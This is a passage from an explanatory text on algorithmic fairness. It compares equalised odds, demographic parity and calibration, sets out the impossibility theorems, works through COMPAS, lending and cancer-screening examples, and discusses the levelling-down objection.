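Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute the idea that fairer predictions lead to more crime. They trained models on ProPublica's COMPAS records with a Fairlearn tool that searches through many reweighted versions of a model. From these they picked one that nearly satisfied demographic parity and another that nearly satisfied equalised odds.

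Under demographic parity, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 52.5 per cent for Black people and from 81.9 to 78.2 per cent for everybody else. Under equalised odds, it fell much less for Black people, from 73.8 to 69.2 per cent, and rose for everybody else, from 80.4 to 81.7 per cent. These figures measure how often the models' predictions matched COMPAS's own ratings of high or low risk, because the main data set does not record who reoffended.

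To find out how the models did on rearrest, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai turned to a smaller set of records that followed people for two years. They publish the counts for 1,244 people, from which one can work out the error rates:

| Share rated low risk | Ordinary model | With equalised odds constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Black people not rearrested (359) | 73% | 92% |
| Others not rearrested (444) | 90% | 97% |
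| Black people rearrested (262) | 24% | 51% |
| Others rearrested (179) | 50% | 72% |

The constrained model does not satisfy equalised odds. The gap shrank from 17 to 5 points among people who were not rearrested, but only from 26 to 21 points among people who were. Closing both gaps would require further changes and probably reduce accuracy further.

Under the constraint, the model's correct predictions fell only from 952 to 944, or from 76.5 to 75.9 per cent, because two large changes in its errors almost cancelled out. The number of people rated low risk who were later rearrested rose from 151 to 261, while the number rated high risk who were not rearrested fell from 141 to 39. The constrained model rates 18 per cent of people as high risk, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary model.

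How much is lost in making this improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is as bad as releasing a future offender will see almost no loss. A court that cares mainly about safety will see a much larger loss, because 110 more people are wrongly rated as low risk, an increase of 73 per cent.

The two studies of Broward County reach opposite conclusions mostly because of these choices:

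| Study | Data | Gap left after the constraint | What counts as a loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | US credit scores, 2003 | None | Lender's profit | 19.8% |
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Broward County defendants | None | Public safety | "Large" |
| Cofone and Khern-am-nuai | Broward County defendants | 5 and 21 points | Correct predictions of rearrest | 0.6 points |

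Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's data would have shown a substantial drop in performance if they had required an exact match and counted only rearrests among people rated low risk. Their demographic parity result is also a reason for caution about their method, because that model rated all but 23 of the 1,244 people as low risk and so barely distinguished between them.

They also argue that a prediction problem usually has many models of about the same accuracy, so a developer who looks for a less discriminatory one can often find it without losing accuracy. This is plausible when the existing model predicts much less accurately than the recorded features allow, but searching cannot help once the worst-predicted group is already predicted as well as those features allow. They further argue that arrest records are biased, which would make accuracy on those records a poor measure of what is lost.

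### Whose predictions get worse?

An overall accuracy figure does not show how the loss is shared between groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) examined this in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* by running sample code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient algorithm was used to train decision trees on the census income data in three separate runs, which equalised the share of "yes" predictions, the true positive rate and the true negative rate (1 minus the false positive rate). Each time, the worse-off group improved and the better-off group got worse. Men's true positive rate fell, as did women's true negative rate. A reweighting method from the IBM toolkit also narrowed the gap between the sexes, with women gaining and men losing.

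None of these runs imposed equalised odds, which constrains both rates. But each sex started with the better result on one rate, so a model that met equalised odds would probably have done worse on one rate for each sex. Groups E and F lost accuracy at their shared point for the same reason.

Both groups' predictions change because the algorithm tries to close the gap in the way that adds the fewest mistakes. Suppose two groups contain the same number of high earners, and the model finds more of them in one group than in the other. The algorithm can narrow the gap by changing some "no" predictions to "yes" in the group where it finds fewer. Once it has used up the borderline cases, it has to pick people with, say, a 20 per cent chance of a high income. Each correct "yes" among them comes with four wrong ones, a net increase of three mistakes. The algorithm could instead change "yes" to "no"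 in the other group for people with a 55 per cent chance. For every 100 people changed, it misses 55 high earners and corrects 45 mistakes, a net increase of 10 mistakes, or about 0.18 for each high earner missed. An algorithm that tries to preserve accuracy will therefore choose the second option.

Mistakes of the second kind bring the numbers closer without helping anybody in the worse-off group, which is why Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result levelling down. They also complain that researchers usually publish only the gap between groups, so readers cannot tell whether it closed because one group gained or because the other lost. (Whether such a loss can be justified is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

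### When every group loses

In computer vision the results can be worse. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues tested a range of fairness methods in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as eyeglasses. They compared people labelled male with everybody else and averaged the results over 13 attributes. The existing methods narrowed the gaps in error rates but lowered accuracy in both groups. All but one also lowered the true positive rate, which equal opportunity is meant to protect.

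A large neural network can classify every training image correctly, and so satisfy equalised odds on those images without any fairness method. The gap between groups appears only on new images. Of the three components of error (noise, bias and variance), variance causes most of this gap, meaning that the network generalises less well for one group than for the other. Enforcing equalised odds on the training images cannot reveal this difference, because the network already satisfies it there.

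The gap can still shrink if the network gets worse. Suppose its true positive rate on new images is 0.9 in one group and 0.8 in the other. If something in the training has the same effect as replacing a random fifth of its predictions with coin tosses, the rates become 0.82 and 0.74. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but both groups are worse off. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some methods do something like this by adding noise to the training or including unsuitable artificial images.

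One method creates new training images by blending existing ones inside an image generator. In a test with 10,000 training images, it raised overall accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 per cent and accuracy in the worse-predicted group from 85.7 to 85.9 per cent. The sum of the gaps between the groups in true and false positive rates grew from 33.6 to 34.6 points. The model therefore became slightly less fair by the standard of equalised odds, even though it became more accurate for the worse-predicted group.

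They got a different result when they divided people into four groups by sex and true label, and generated extra images for whichever group the model was handling worst. Accuracy among people labelled male who have eyeglasses is the true positive rate for eyeglasses among people labelled male, so this method directly targets the rates that equalised odds compares. With the full set of 160,000 training images, the lowest of the four accuracies rose from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent and the summed gap fell from 30.9 to 19.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent.

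This is one data set with fairly trivial labels, and a network that reads medical scans might behave differently. The result does show that some of the accuracy losses blamed on fairness come from the method used to enforce it. A developer whose model fits its training data perfectly should measure the gaps between groups on images the model has not seen, and should expect new data on the worst-predicted group to help more than a penalty during training.

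### When a constraint can raise accuracy

All of these estimates treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If the records are biased against one group, a model can score well on them by reproducing the bias, and a constraint that lowers its accuracy on the records may raise its accuracy on the true outcomes. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out conditions under which this happens.

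They assume that the records of an advantaged group are sound and those of a disadvantaged group are not. The disadvantaged group's records may leave out some people who have the good outcome, or wrongly list them as having the bad one. The question is whether a learner that sees only these records will still find the best rule for the true outcomes.

Take 800 majority applicants and 200 minority applicants for loans. In each group half would repay, and a yes-or-no signal about each applicant is right 80 per cent of the time. The best rule is to follow the signal, which gives 800 correct decisions out of 1,000. Now suppose that somebody wrongly records half of the minority's repayers as defaulters:

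| Minority applicants | Would repay | Would default | Recorded as repaying | Recorded as defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good signal | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Bad signal | 20 | 80 | 10 | 90 |

Most minority applicants with a good signal now appear to be defaulters, so an unconstrained learner rejects every minority applicant. The effect of a constraint here depends on which rates it compares.

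Under equal opportunity, the learner compares true positive rates. In the records, the best rule approves 40 of the minority's 50 repayers and 320 of the majority's 400, so it passes the test with a rate of 80 per cent in both groups. The mislabelling removed repayers at random, so it did not change this rate. The learner chooses the best rule because refusing the whole minority would also require refusing the whole majority, which would add 240 mistakes there.

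Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and the mislabelling distorts these. The best rule approves 60 of the minority's 150 recorded defaulters, or 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the majority. Most of those 60 would have repaid, but the learner has only the recorded labels. To equalise the rates, it approves more of the majority's defaulters until their rate is also 40 per cent.

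| Constraint, imposed on the biased records | Correct in majority, of 800 | Correct in minority, of 200 | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 100 | 740 |
| Equal opportunity | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Equalised odds | 560 | 160 | 720 |

Equal opportunity recovers all the lost accuracy. Equalised odds improves predictions for the minority but worsens them by more for the majority, so total accuracy ends up below that of the unconstrained learner. It also fails to equalise the groups' error rates on the true outcomes, where the false positive rate is now 40 per cent in the majority and 20 per cent in the minority.

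Equalised odds does better when some of the minority's repayers are missing from the records but none are mislabelled. If only a fifth of them remain, 16 with a good signal and 4 with a bad one, the best rule still has a true positive rate of 80 per cent. Its false positive rate is still 20 per cent because no defaulters are missing. The best rule therefore passes both tests, and either constraint leads the learner to it.

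Blum and Stangl state the conditions in general form. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population and η the error rate of the best rule. If a fraction β of that group's good outcomes remains in the data, both equal opportunity and equalised odds recover the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

If instead somebody has mislabelled a fraction ν of the group's good outcomes, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

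(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

and equalised odds does not recover it for any ν above zero. In both formulas the first term measures how many extra mistakes the learner would make in the majority by refusing everybody, and the second measures the change in recorded mistakes in the minority. In the mislabelling example the total is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.44, comfortably above zero.

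When both kinds of bias are present, equal opportunity also needs a second inequality to hold, which rules out approving everybody. Both inequalities hold, however severe the bias, if the disadvantaged group is less than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time. Giving more weight to the disadvantaged group's good outcomes, instead of imposing a constraint, also works against either kind of bias alone but can fail when the two occur together.

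These results rest on strong assumptions. The training data are unlimited, the bias depends only on a person's group and outcome, and the best rule approves the same share of both groups and is equally accurate in both. Such a rule already satisfies equalised odds on the true outcomes, so requiring it does not reduce accuracy. The bank's predictions, however, are worse in group B even when every record is right, so Blum and Stangl's theorem does not imply that the bank could avoid its loss.

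The theorem also bears on the claim that arrest records are biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey estimates that Black people make up about 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users in the United States but 29 per cent of drug arrests. They infer that a constrained model, although worse at predicting rearrest, should be no worse at predicting reoffending. The example of the mislabelled repayers shows that their conclusion does not follow for equalised odds. If police arrest people who have done nothing, the records contain the kind of error that equalised odds cannot correct. If police catch a larger share of the offenders in one group, the errors are in the other group's records, where offenders appear as law-abiding, and the theorem does not cover that case.

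Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that there is reliable data on who is arrested but not on who commits crimes. Without reliable data on who commits crimes, nobody can check whether the constraint made predictions of reoffending better or worse.

Their second example, on mortgages, has the same difficulty. An earlier study that Khern-am-nuai co-wrote trained a model on American mortgage applications from 2019, then constrained it to approve similar shares of Black and other applicants. The gap in approval rates fell from 17.4 to 1.5 points. Accuracy fell by about 15 points for Black applicants and 2 points for others, and the false positive rate rose by 362 per cent. But the model had learned from lenders' past decisions, so a "false positive" was an application that the model approved and a lender had refused, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. If lenders had been turning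 away creditworthy Black applicants, some of those false positives were sound approvals. To find out how many, a researcher would need to know whether the refused applicants would have repaid loans they never received.

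## Can equalised odds hold together with other tests of fairness?

When the bank gives groups A and B the same false positive rate (0.3) and true positive rate (0.7), its approvals also become equally reliable, with 70 per cent of borrowers in each group repaying. This happens only because both groups have a base rate of one half. When base rates differ, equal error rates and equally reliable approvals are incompatible except in special cases. Demographic parity also generally conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ.

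### Equal error rates and reliable approvals

Groups C and D, which illustrated the four lending rules, each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay in C and 20 in D. Suppose a model satisfies equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 35 of 50 | 14 of 20 |
| Defaulters approved | 15 of 50 | 24 of 80 |
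| Share of approved applicants who repay | 70% (35 of 50) | 37% (14 of 38) |
| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 30% (15 of 50) | 10% (6 of 62) |

The model approves the same share of defaulters in both groups, but D has more defaulters, so more of D's approvals go to people who will not repay.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. Let p be a group's base rate and v the share of its "yes" predictions that are right. Correct "yes" predictions make up p × (true positive rate) of the group, and wrong ones make up (1 − p) × (false positive rate). The ratio of wrong to correct ones is also (1 − v)/v, by the definition of v. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives

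false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate

This holds for any yes-or-no predictor. If v is the same in two groups and p is not, the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate must differ between them, so the groups cannot match on both rates. If the true positive rate in D stayed at 0.7, the false positive rate there would have to fall from 0.3 to 0.075 for a "yes" to be right 70 per cent of the time. Apart from approving nobody, the only exception is a model that never approves a defaulter, which has a v of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, whatever the base rates.

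The identity explains much of the COMPAS dispute. In Chouldechova's version of the Broward County data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If a "higher risk" rating is equally likely to be right for both groups, the ratio of false to true positive rates must be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. In ProPublica's figures it was 1.4 times as high, because the rating was right slightly more often for black defendants.

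### Calibrated scores

Northpointe's defence of COMPAS concerned its scores, but even when scores are calibrated, the "yes" predictions based on them can be right more often for one group than for another. In lending, for example, two groups may have the same repayment rate at every score, but if one group's approved applicants cluster just above the cut-off, a smaller share of them will repay.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores face a conflict of their own. They asked for three things:

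- calibration within groups: of the people in a group with a score of 0.6, for example, 60 per cent have the outcome;
- balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the negative class: people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups.

Together, the two balance conditions are a looser form of equalised odds, because they compare only average scores. Even so, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet both of them and be calibrated within groups only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

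The reason is short enough to work through with C and D. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of repayers and z the average score of defaulters, and suppose that both are the same in C and D. Then

C: 0.5x + 0.5z = 0.5

D: 0.2x + 0.8z = 0.2

The only solution is x = 1 and z = 0, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One of these, giving everybody the base rate as their score, always exists but is useless.

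Accepting small gaps doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score which nearly meets the conditions must nearly be one of the two exceptions. If the averages in C and D may differ by up to 0.05, repayers must still score at least 0.83 higher than defaulters on average (1 − 0.05/0.3, where 0.3 is the difference in base rates). For base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, the minimum is 0.58. COMPAS gave its "higher risk" rating to reoffenders only 27 to 29 percentage points more often than to other defendants of the same race.

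Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which condition to give up. Without calibration, a judge who sees the same score on two defendants of different races has a reason to treat them differently, because the score implies a different risk for each. Without balance, people who will never reoffend get higher scores in one group than in the other, although they have "done nothing to warrant" them. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges who estimate probabilities as much as to software.

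### Keeping calibration and equalising one error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (*On Fairness and Calibration*) looked for a compromise that keeps calibration in both groups and equalises only one kind of error, or one weighted sum of the two kinds.

Suppose the bank's scores are calibrated in C and D and it wants repayers to have the same average score in both. At the start, repayers average 0.7 in C and 0.6 in D. If the bank has no way to improve its scores for D, it has to make its scores for C less informative. It picks half of C's applicants at random and replaces their scores with 0.5, the group's base rate:

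| Average score | C before | C after | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Defaulters | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The scores in C are still calibrated, because half of the people whose information the bank withheld will repay, which matches their new score of 0.5. But the gap between defaulters in C and in D has grown from 0.2 to 0.3, and nobody in D is better off.

In general, the share of people whose scores the bank must replace is

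(cost in the worse-predicted group − cost in the better-predicted group) / (cost of giving everybody in the better-predicted group its base rate − cost in the better-predicted group)

Here the cost is the average amount by which repayers' scores fall short of 1, and the share is (0.4 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.5. If the average score of repayers in D were below 0.5, the share would be more than 1 and the method would fail, because C's repayers would still average 0.5 even if the bank withheld every score.

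Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated scores meet the requirement with fewer errors when neither group's scores can be improved. They also prove that equalising two different costs while keeping calibration requires perfect prediction. They dislike their own solution because it harms one group without helping the other and withholds information from people at random.

Pleiss and colleagues tried this on three data sets. For predicting high incomes, equalising the false negative rates of men and women widened the gap in their false positive rates, as it does for C and D. For predicting heart disease in middle-aged and older patients, the weighted costs were already almost equal, so little had to change. For COMPAS, they could not equalise false positive rates. The average risk score of black defendants who did not reoffend was so high that white defendants would not have matched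 it even if each had been given the white base rate as a score. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

### A calibrated score with equal error rates in the decisions

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) reach a more hopeful conclusion about COMPAS by requiring the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to satisfy equalised odds. The impossibility results instead place both requirements on the same output, either the score or the yes-or-no prediction.

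The table for C and D shows how this can work. A lender can score each applicant by the repayment rate of their cell: 0.70 for approved applicants in C and 0.30 for refused ones, and 0.37 and 0.10 in D. These scores are calibrated by construction. If the lender applies a single cut-off of 0.35 to everybody, it approves the same people as the model did, so the decisions have a false positive rate of 0.3 and a true positive rate of 0.7 in both groups. The lender also has no reason to look at an applicant's group, because the score already accounts for it.

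The method depends on the cut-off, which follows from the lender's costs. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with cut-off c only if, in every group, the share of people with the outcome is at least c among those approved and below c among those refused. For C and D at (0.3, 0.7), c has to be above 0.30 and no higher than 0.37. A lender that breaks even when 82 per cent of borrowers repay would need much better predictions, because in D it would have to approve repayers at least 18 times as often as defaulters. Equalised odds would then require the same ratio in C.

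More informative features make these conditions easier to meet, because they raise the groups' ROC curves and so give more shared points to choose from. When one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, the only solutions left approve almost nobody or almost everybody.

On the COMPAS data, with a cut-off of 0.54, Reich and Vijaykumar equalised both error rates between black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. This does not contradict Pleiss and colleagues, who tried to equalise average scores, because Reich and Vijaykumar's method leaves those averages different between the groups, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires. A judge who reads the score as well as the label "high risk" would still see the difference.

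A second test used an American household survey with more than 1,800 features to predict who could pay their rent, mortgage and bills two years later. It required only equal opportunity between people with and without education beyond secondary school.

| | Creditworthy people approved, more educated | Creditworthy people approved, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
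| Calibrated score, equal true positive rates | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate score without sensitive features | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equalising the rates raised the lender's loss by 3 per cent, and calibration did not raise it further. Leaving out sensitive features, as many firms do for the sake of fairness, cost the lender more and led it to approve fewer creditworthy people in both groups.

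Under this method, 70 per cent of approved applicants in C repay, compared with 37 per cent in D, as Chouldechova's identity requires. The score also equalises error rates at only one cut-off, or over a narrow range if the designer plans for it. A lender who used the four scores above with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve 70 per cent of the repayers in C and none in D.

### Changing the base rates

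The other exception in the theorem is equal base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* considers cases where people choose their behaviour partly because of how a system will classify them, as taxpayers do when they decide whether to file honestly. In its model, a person obeys a rule if the personal cost of doing so is no more than

stakes × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

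where the stakes are what a favourable decision is worth, and the difference in rates is how much obeying improves the chance of getting one.

An authority can first equalise the error rates and then adjust the stakes until both groups obey equally often. The base rates then match, so favourable decisions are equally reliable for both groups too. Suppose the burden of obeying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other, and the shared rates are (0.3, 0.7). With stakes of 2.5 for everybody, 84 per cent of the first group obey and 50 per cent of the second. To bring the second group up to 84 per cent, the authority must double that group's stakes to 5.

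This replaces one conflict with another, because the same decision now has different consequences for different groups. The paper proves that unequal stakes are unavoidable when one group's costs are higher across the whole range, as they are here. Otherwise, equal stakes can sometimes be enough. Unequal stakes have precedents, such as fines that rise with income. The model does not apply to medical diagnosis or to past convictions, which nobody can change in response to a classifier.

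### Demographic parity

A group's share of "yes" predictions is p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate). If two groups have the same error rates, subtracting one share from the other gives

gap in "yes" predictions = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

Bargh and colleagues prove from this that equalised odds and demographic parity can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the model does no better than a lottery because its two error rates are equal. In their example, a mortgage lender that approves 70 per cent of repayers and 30 per cent of defaulters in both groups approves 43 per cent of experienced workers and 34 per cent of young ones. It can instead satisfy demographic parity by approving 30 per cent of each group, and still reach 70 per cent of repayers in both, but then it lends to 26 per cent of young defaulters and 10 per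 cent of experienced ones.

*Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) uses the same formula to argue that equalised odds narrows the difference in outcomes between groups unless prediction is perfect, and narrows it more when predictions are worse. For example, the base rates of C and D differ by 30 points, but at (0.3, 0.7) the shares approved are 50 and 38 per cent, a difference of only 12 points. In practice, equalised odds therefore shrinks real differences between groups, which matters to people who support it because they expect it to leave those differences alone.

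### Can a longer list of tests settle the matter?

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equalised odds and equal reliability. They apply each criterion to the whole range of scores.

They also give a minimum for the inequality that a useful model must leave. For yes-or-no predictions, they add the gap in approval rates between groups to the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. This total must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between a group's true and false positive rates. For C and D, with a false positive rate of 0.3 and a true positive rate of 0.7, the minimum is 0.12, which is exactly the approval gap that equalised odds leaves. For COMPAS, where base rates differ by 12 points and the true and false positive rates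 differ by about 0.3, the minimum is below 4 points. The conflict with demographic parity is therefore small where groups have similar base rates or the model predicts poorly.

Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is that, for any finite list of fairness criteria, some criterion outside the list fails whenever the two groups' data differ at all, even if base rates are equal. Many tests compare the average of some quantity between groups, and two groups can match on any finite number of averages while differing elsewhere. For example, suppose 70 per cent of repayers in each group score above 0.5, but in one group those repayers all score above 0.9 and in the other none do. The true positive rates are equal at a cut-off of 0.5 but differ by 70 percentage points at 0.9. Even if the rates matched at both cut-offs, they could still differ at 0.7.

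This result is weaker than it sounds, because the criteria it covers include comparisons that hardly anyone would call tests of fairness, such as whether the groups have the same average age. It also does not affect an audit of equalised odds for yes-or-no predictions, which needs only two rates per group. However, it does undermine the idea that passing a long checklist makes a model fair.

Their experiments also support the limit on equalised odds. They used three data sets, two on income and one on COMPAS, and split each at random in ten ways. In all 30 cases, the largest difference between true and false positive rates under exact equalised odds equalled the largest that any threshold achieved in the harder-to-predict group.

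Because the criteria conflict, it is sensible to choose between them according to how the prediction will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) agrees with Zafar and colleagues on equal false positive rates for detention. It suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold.

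### The objection that error rates depend on how risk is spread

Some critics think that unequal error rates do not always mean unfair treatment. Suppose a court detains every defendant whose risk of reoffending is above 40 per cent. Groups L and M each have 200 defendants, 60 of whom would reoffend.

| | L | M |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 100 people at 50%, 100 at 10% | 200 people at 30% |
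| Detained | 100 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 36% (50 of 140) | 0% (0 of 140) |
| True positive rate | 83% (50 of 60) | 0% (0 of 60) |

The estimates are calibrated, the base rates are equal and the court applies one threshold to everybody. The error rates differ only because risk is spread out in L and concentrated in M. To equalise them, the court would have to detain some people while releasing others it considers equally dangerous.

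A group's error rates can also change without the court treating anyone differently. When the court detained only high-risk defendants, the false positive rates of groups J and K were 40 and 18 per cent. Suppose the police arrest another 200 people from J, each with a 10 per cent chance of rearrest, and the court releases them all. J's false positive rate falls to 18 per cent (60 of 330) and the true positive rates also become equal. The court now satisfies equalised odds, although the people it detained from J are no better off and 200 more people have been arrested.

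Defenders of error rates have several replies. Chouldechova argues that the consequences are unequal whatever the cause. If defendants rated high risk serve three years and the others serve one, then among people who would not reoffend, black defendants serve longer on average than white defendants, by two years times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates of 45 per cent for black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants, the difference is 0.44 years, or about five months. Where a high rating brings help instead of punishment, as it is meant to with some tools, the same gap would favour black defendants.

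*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* argues in reply that if error rates differ, people in one group have less incentive to obey the law than people in the other. In M, the chance of detention is zero whether or not a person obeys the law.

Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds on the same ground as equal opportunity, that the decision maker should bear the burden of poor prediction. This reply is strong for L and M. Everybody in M has an estimated risk of 30 per cent because the court's records do not distinguish between them. With better records the court might find that M, like L, has 100 people at 50 per cent and 100 at 10 per cent, and the error rates would then match without any change of threshold. The spread of estimated risk in a group depends partly on its members and partly on what the court has measured.

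The reply is weaker for J and K. The court's records sort both groups into the same two levels of risk, and J has more people at the higher level. Better records might narrow or widen that gap. The critics seem right that unequal error rates alone do not show that a court has treated anybody unfairly. But a single threshold may still be unfair, since people's scores may be higher or lower because of their group.

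### Two cases with the same statistics

It may be impossible to tell from the statistics whether a score does this. Hardt and colleagues show why with two imagined cases, one involving a record of past behaviour and the other wealth.

Both cases have two groups of equal size, coded +1 and −1. About 88 per cent of the first group repay and 12 per cent of the second. In the record case, an applicant's payment record averages +1 among repayers and −1 among defaulters in both groups, with random variation around those averages. The most accurate score adds the group code to the record, which raises everyone in the first group by 1 and lowers everyone in the second by 1. In the wealth case, the most accurate score is wealth itself.

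Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the most accurate score has the same relation to outcomes and groups in both cases. In both, subtracting the group code from it gives the best score that satisfies equalised odds. Consider two applicants with the same most accurate score:

| | Applicant from group +1 | Applicant from group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of repaying | 73% | 73% |
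| Score that satisfies equalised odds | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Record case | record of −0.5 | record of 1.5 |
| Wealth case | wealth of 0.5 | wealth of 0.5 |

A lender that uses the equalised-odds score with a cut-off of 0 refuses the applicant from group +1 and approves the other. In the record case this decision seems right, because the approved applicant has a much better record, and the most accurate score had hidden this by adjusting for group. In the wealth case the lender turns away one of two equally wealthy applicants because of that applicant's group.

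A test that uses only predictions, outcomes and groups must give the same result in both cases, because those data are identical. The most accurate score fails equalised odds and passes equal reliability both times, even when it marks people up or down by group. Combining the tests therefore does not distinguish the cases either.

Seeing the features would not let an auditor tell the cases apart either. The same data could include all the features, with wealth always equal to the record plus the group code, and fit either account of what causes repayment. The auditor needs evidence from outside the data set, such as whether people who come into money become more likely to repay.

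## Is it justified to make predictions worse for one group so that all are equal?

When the bank meets equalised odds by reversing a quarter of its predictions in group A, it makes 160 more mistakes there and corrects none in group B. Whether this can be justified depends on how much equality matters when nobody gains from it. Philosophers debated that question long before anyone applied it to prediction.

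### The levelling-down objection

A society can make two groups equal by raising the worse-off group or by lowering the better-off one. In the 1990s Derek Parfit argued that the second way is a problem for anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, because they must accept that it is an improvement, in one respect, when the better-off lose something and nobody gains. He called this the levelling-down objection. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of ending unequal access to public housing by abolishing public housing.

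The levelling-down objection relies on the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, rejects this idea. He thinks levelling down improves things in one respect but can still make them worse overall, because equality is not the only thing that matters. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so the objection is decisive only against strict egalitarians, who care about equality alone.

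Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that much research on fair prediction is strictly egalitarian by accident, because researchers judge methods only by the gap between groups. Someone who values accuracy as well as equality has to ask what benefit of equality justifies the extra mistakes.

### A missed tumour

Their main example is an imaginary AI system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and finds a smaller share of future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can first reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to more needless scans. At some point the developer decides that any more false alarms would be unacceptable. The developer can then close the remaining gap only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, so that the system misses more of their cancers.

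To see how equalised odds differs from equal opportunity in this example, which has no figures, suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop cancer.

| | Black patients: cancers found | Black patients: needless scans | White patients: cancers found | White patients: needless scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| More Black patients called in | 70 | 180 | 80 | 90 |
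| Equal opportunity by levelling down | 70 | 180 | 70 | 60 |
| Equalised odds | 70 | 180 | 70 | 180 |

Achieving equal opportunity by levelling down leaves ten more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patient. Equalised odds does the same and also sends 90 more healthy white patients for scans.

A hospital that had to meet only equal opportunity could avoid this by calling in more Black patients until it found 80 of their cancers too. Even if that took 360 needless scans, white patients would lose nothing. Under equalised odds, the hospital would also have to scan 360 healthy white patients. As long as the system predicts less well for Black patients, equalised odds must make predictions worse for white patients in some way.

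Making predictions worse for one group solely to make all groups equal is hard to justify. A correct diagnosis for a white patient takes nothing away from a Black patient, so withholding it does not help the Black patient.

### Scarce places

The situation is different when scans, loans or university places are limited, because one that is refused to one person can go to another. Suppose the bank has money for only 400 loans. If it wants as many as possible repaid, it will lend to the 400 people in A whom the model expects to repay, and to nobody in B.

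| Rule for 400 loans | Loans in A | Repaid in A | Loans in B | Repaid in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest applicants first | 400 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Move 80 loans to B, still following the model | 320 | 288 | 80 | 56 |
| Equalised odds | 320 | 224 | 80 | 56 |

Equalised odds puts both groups at (0.24, 0.56), the best shared point that uses exactly 400 loans. Group B gains 80 loans, 56 of which go to people who will repay, while 136 fewer repayers in A get one. Of those 136, 72 lose out because the bank moved 80 loans to B. The other 64 lose out because the bank has to choose less carefully within A, so their loans go to people in A who will default. Someone could think it fair to move loans to B and still object to choosing less carefully within A.

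Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some levelling down where resources are limited and one group has an entrenched advantage. Their example is American college sport. Colleges spend far more on prestigious men's teams than on women's, and most could not afford to raise every team to that level. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that this helps the case for equal error rates, because a classifier labels people without any information about how much there is to share out. But the classifier's user often has that information, so their argument is stronger for the cancer system than for a university with a fixed number of places.

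### The incentive to predict better

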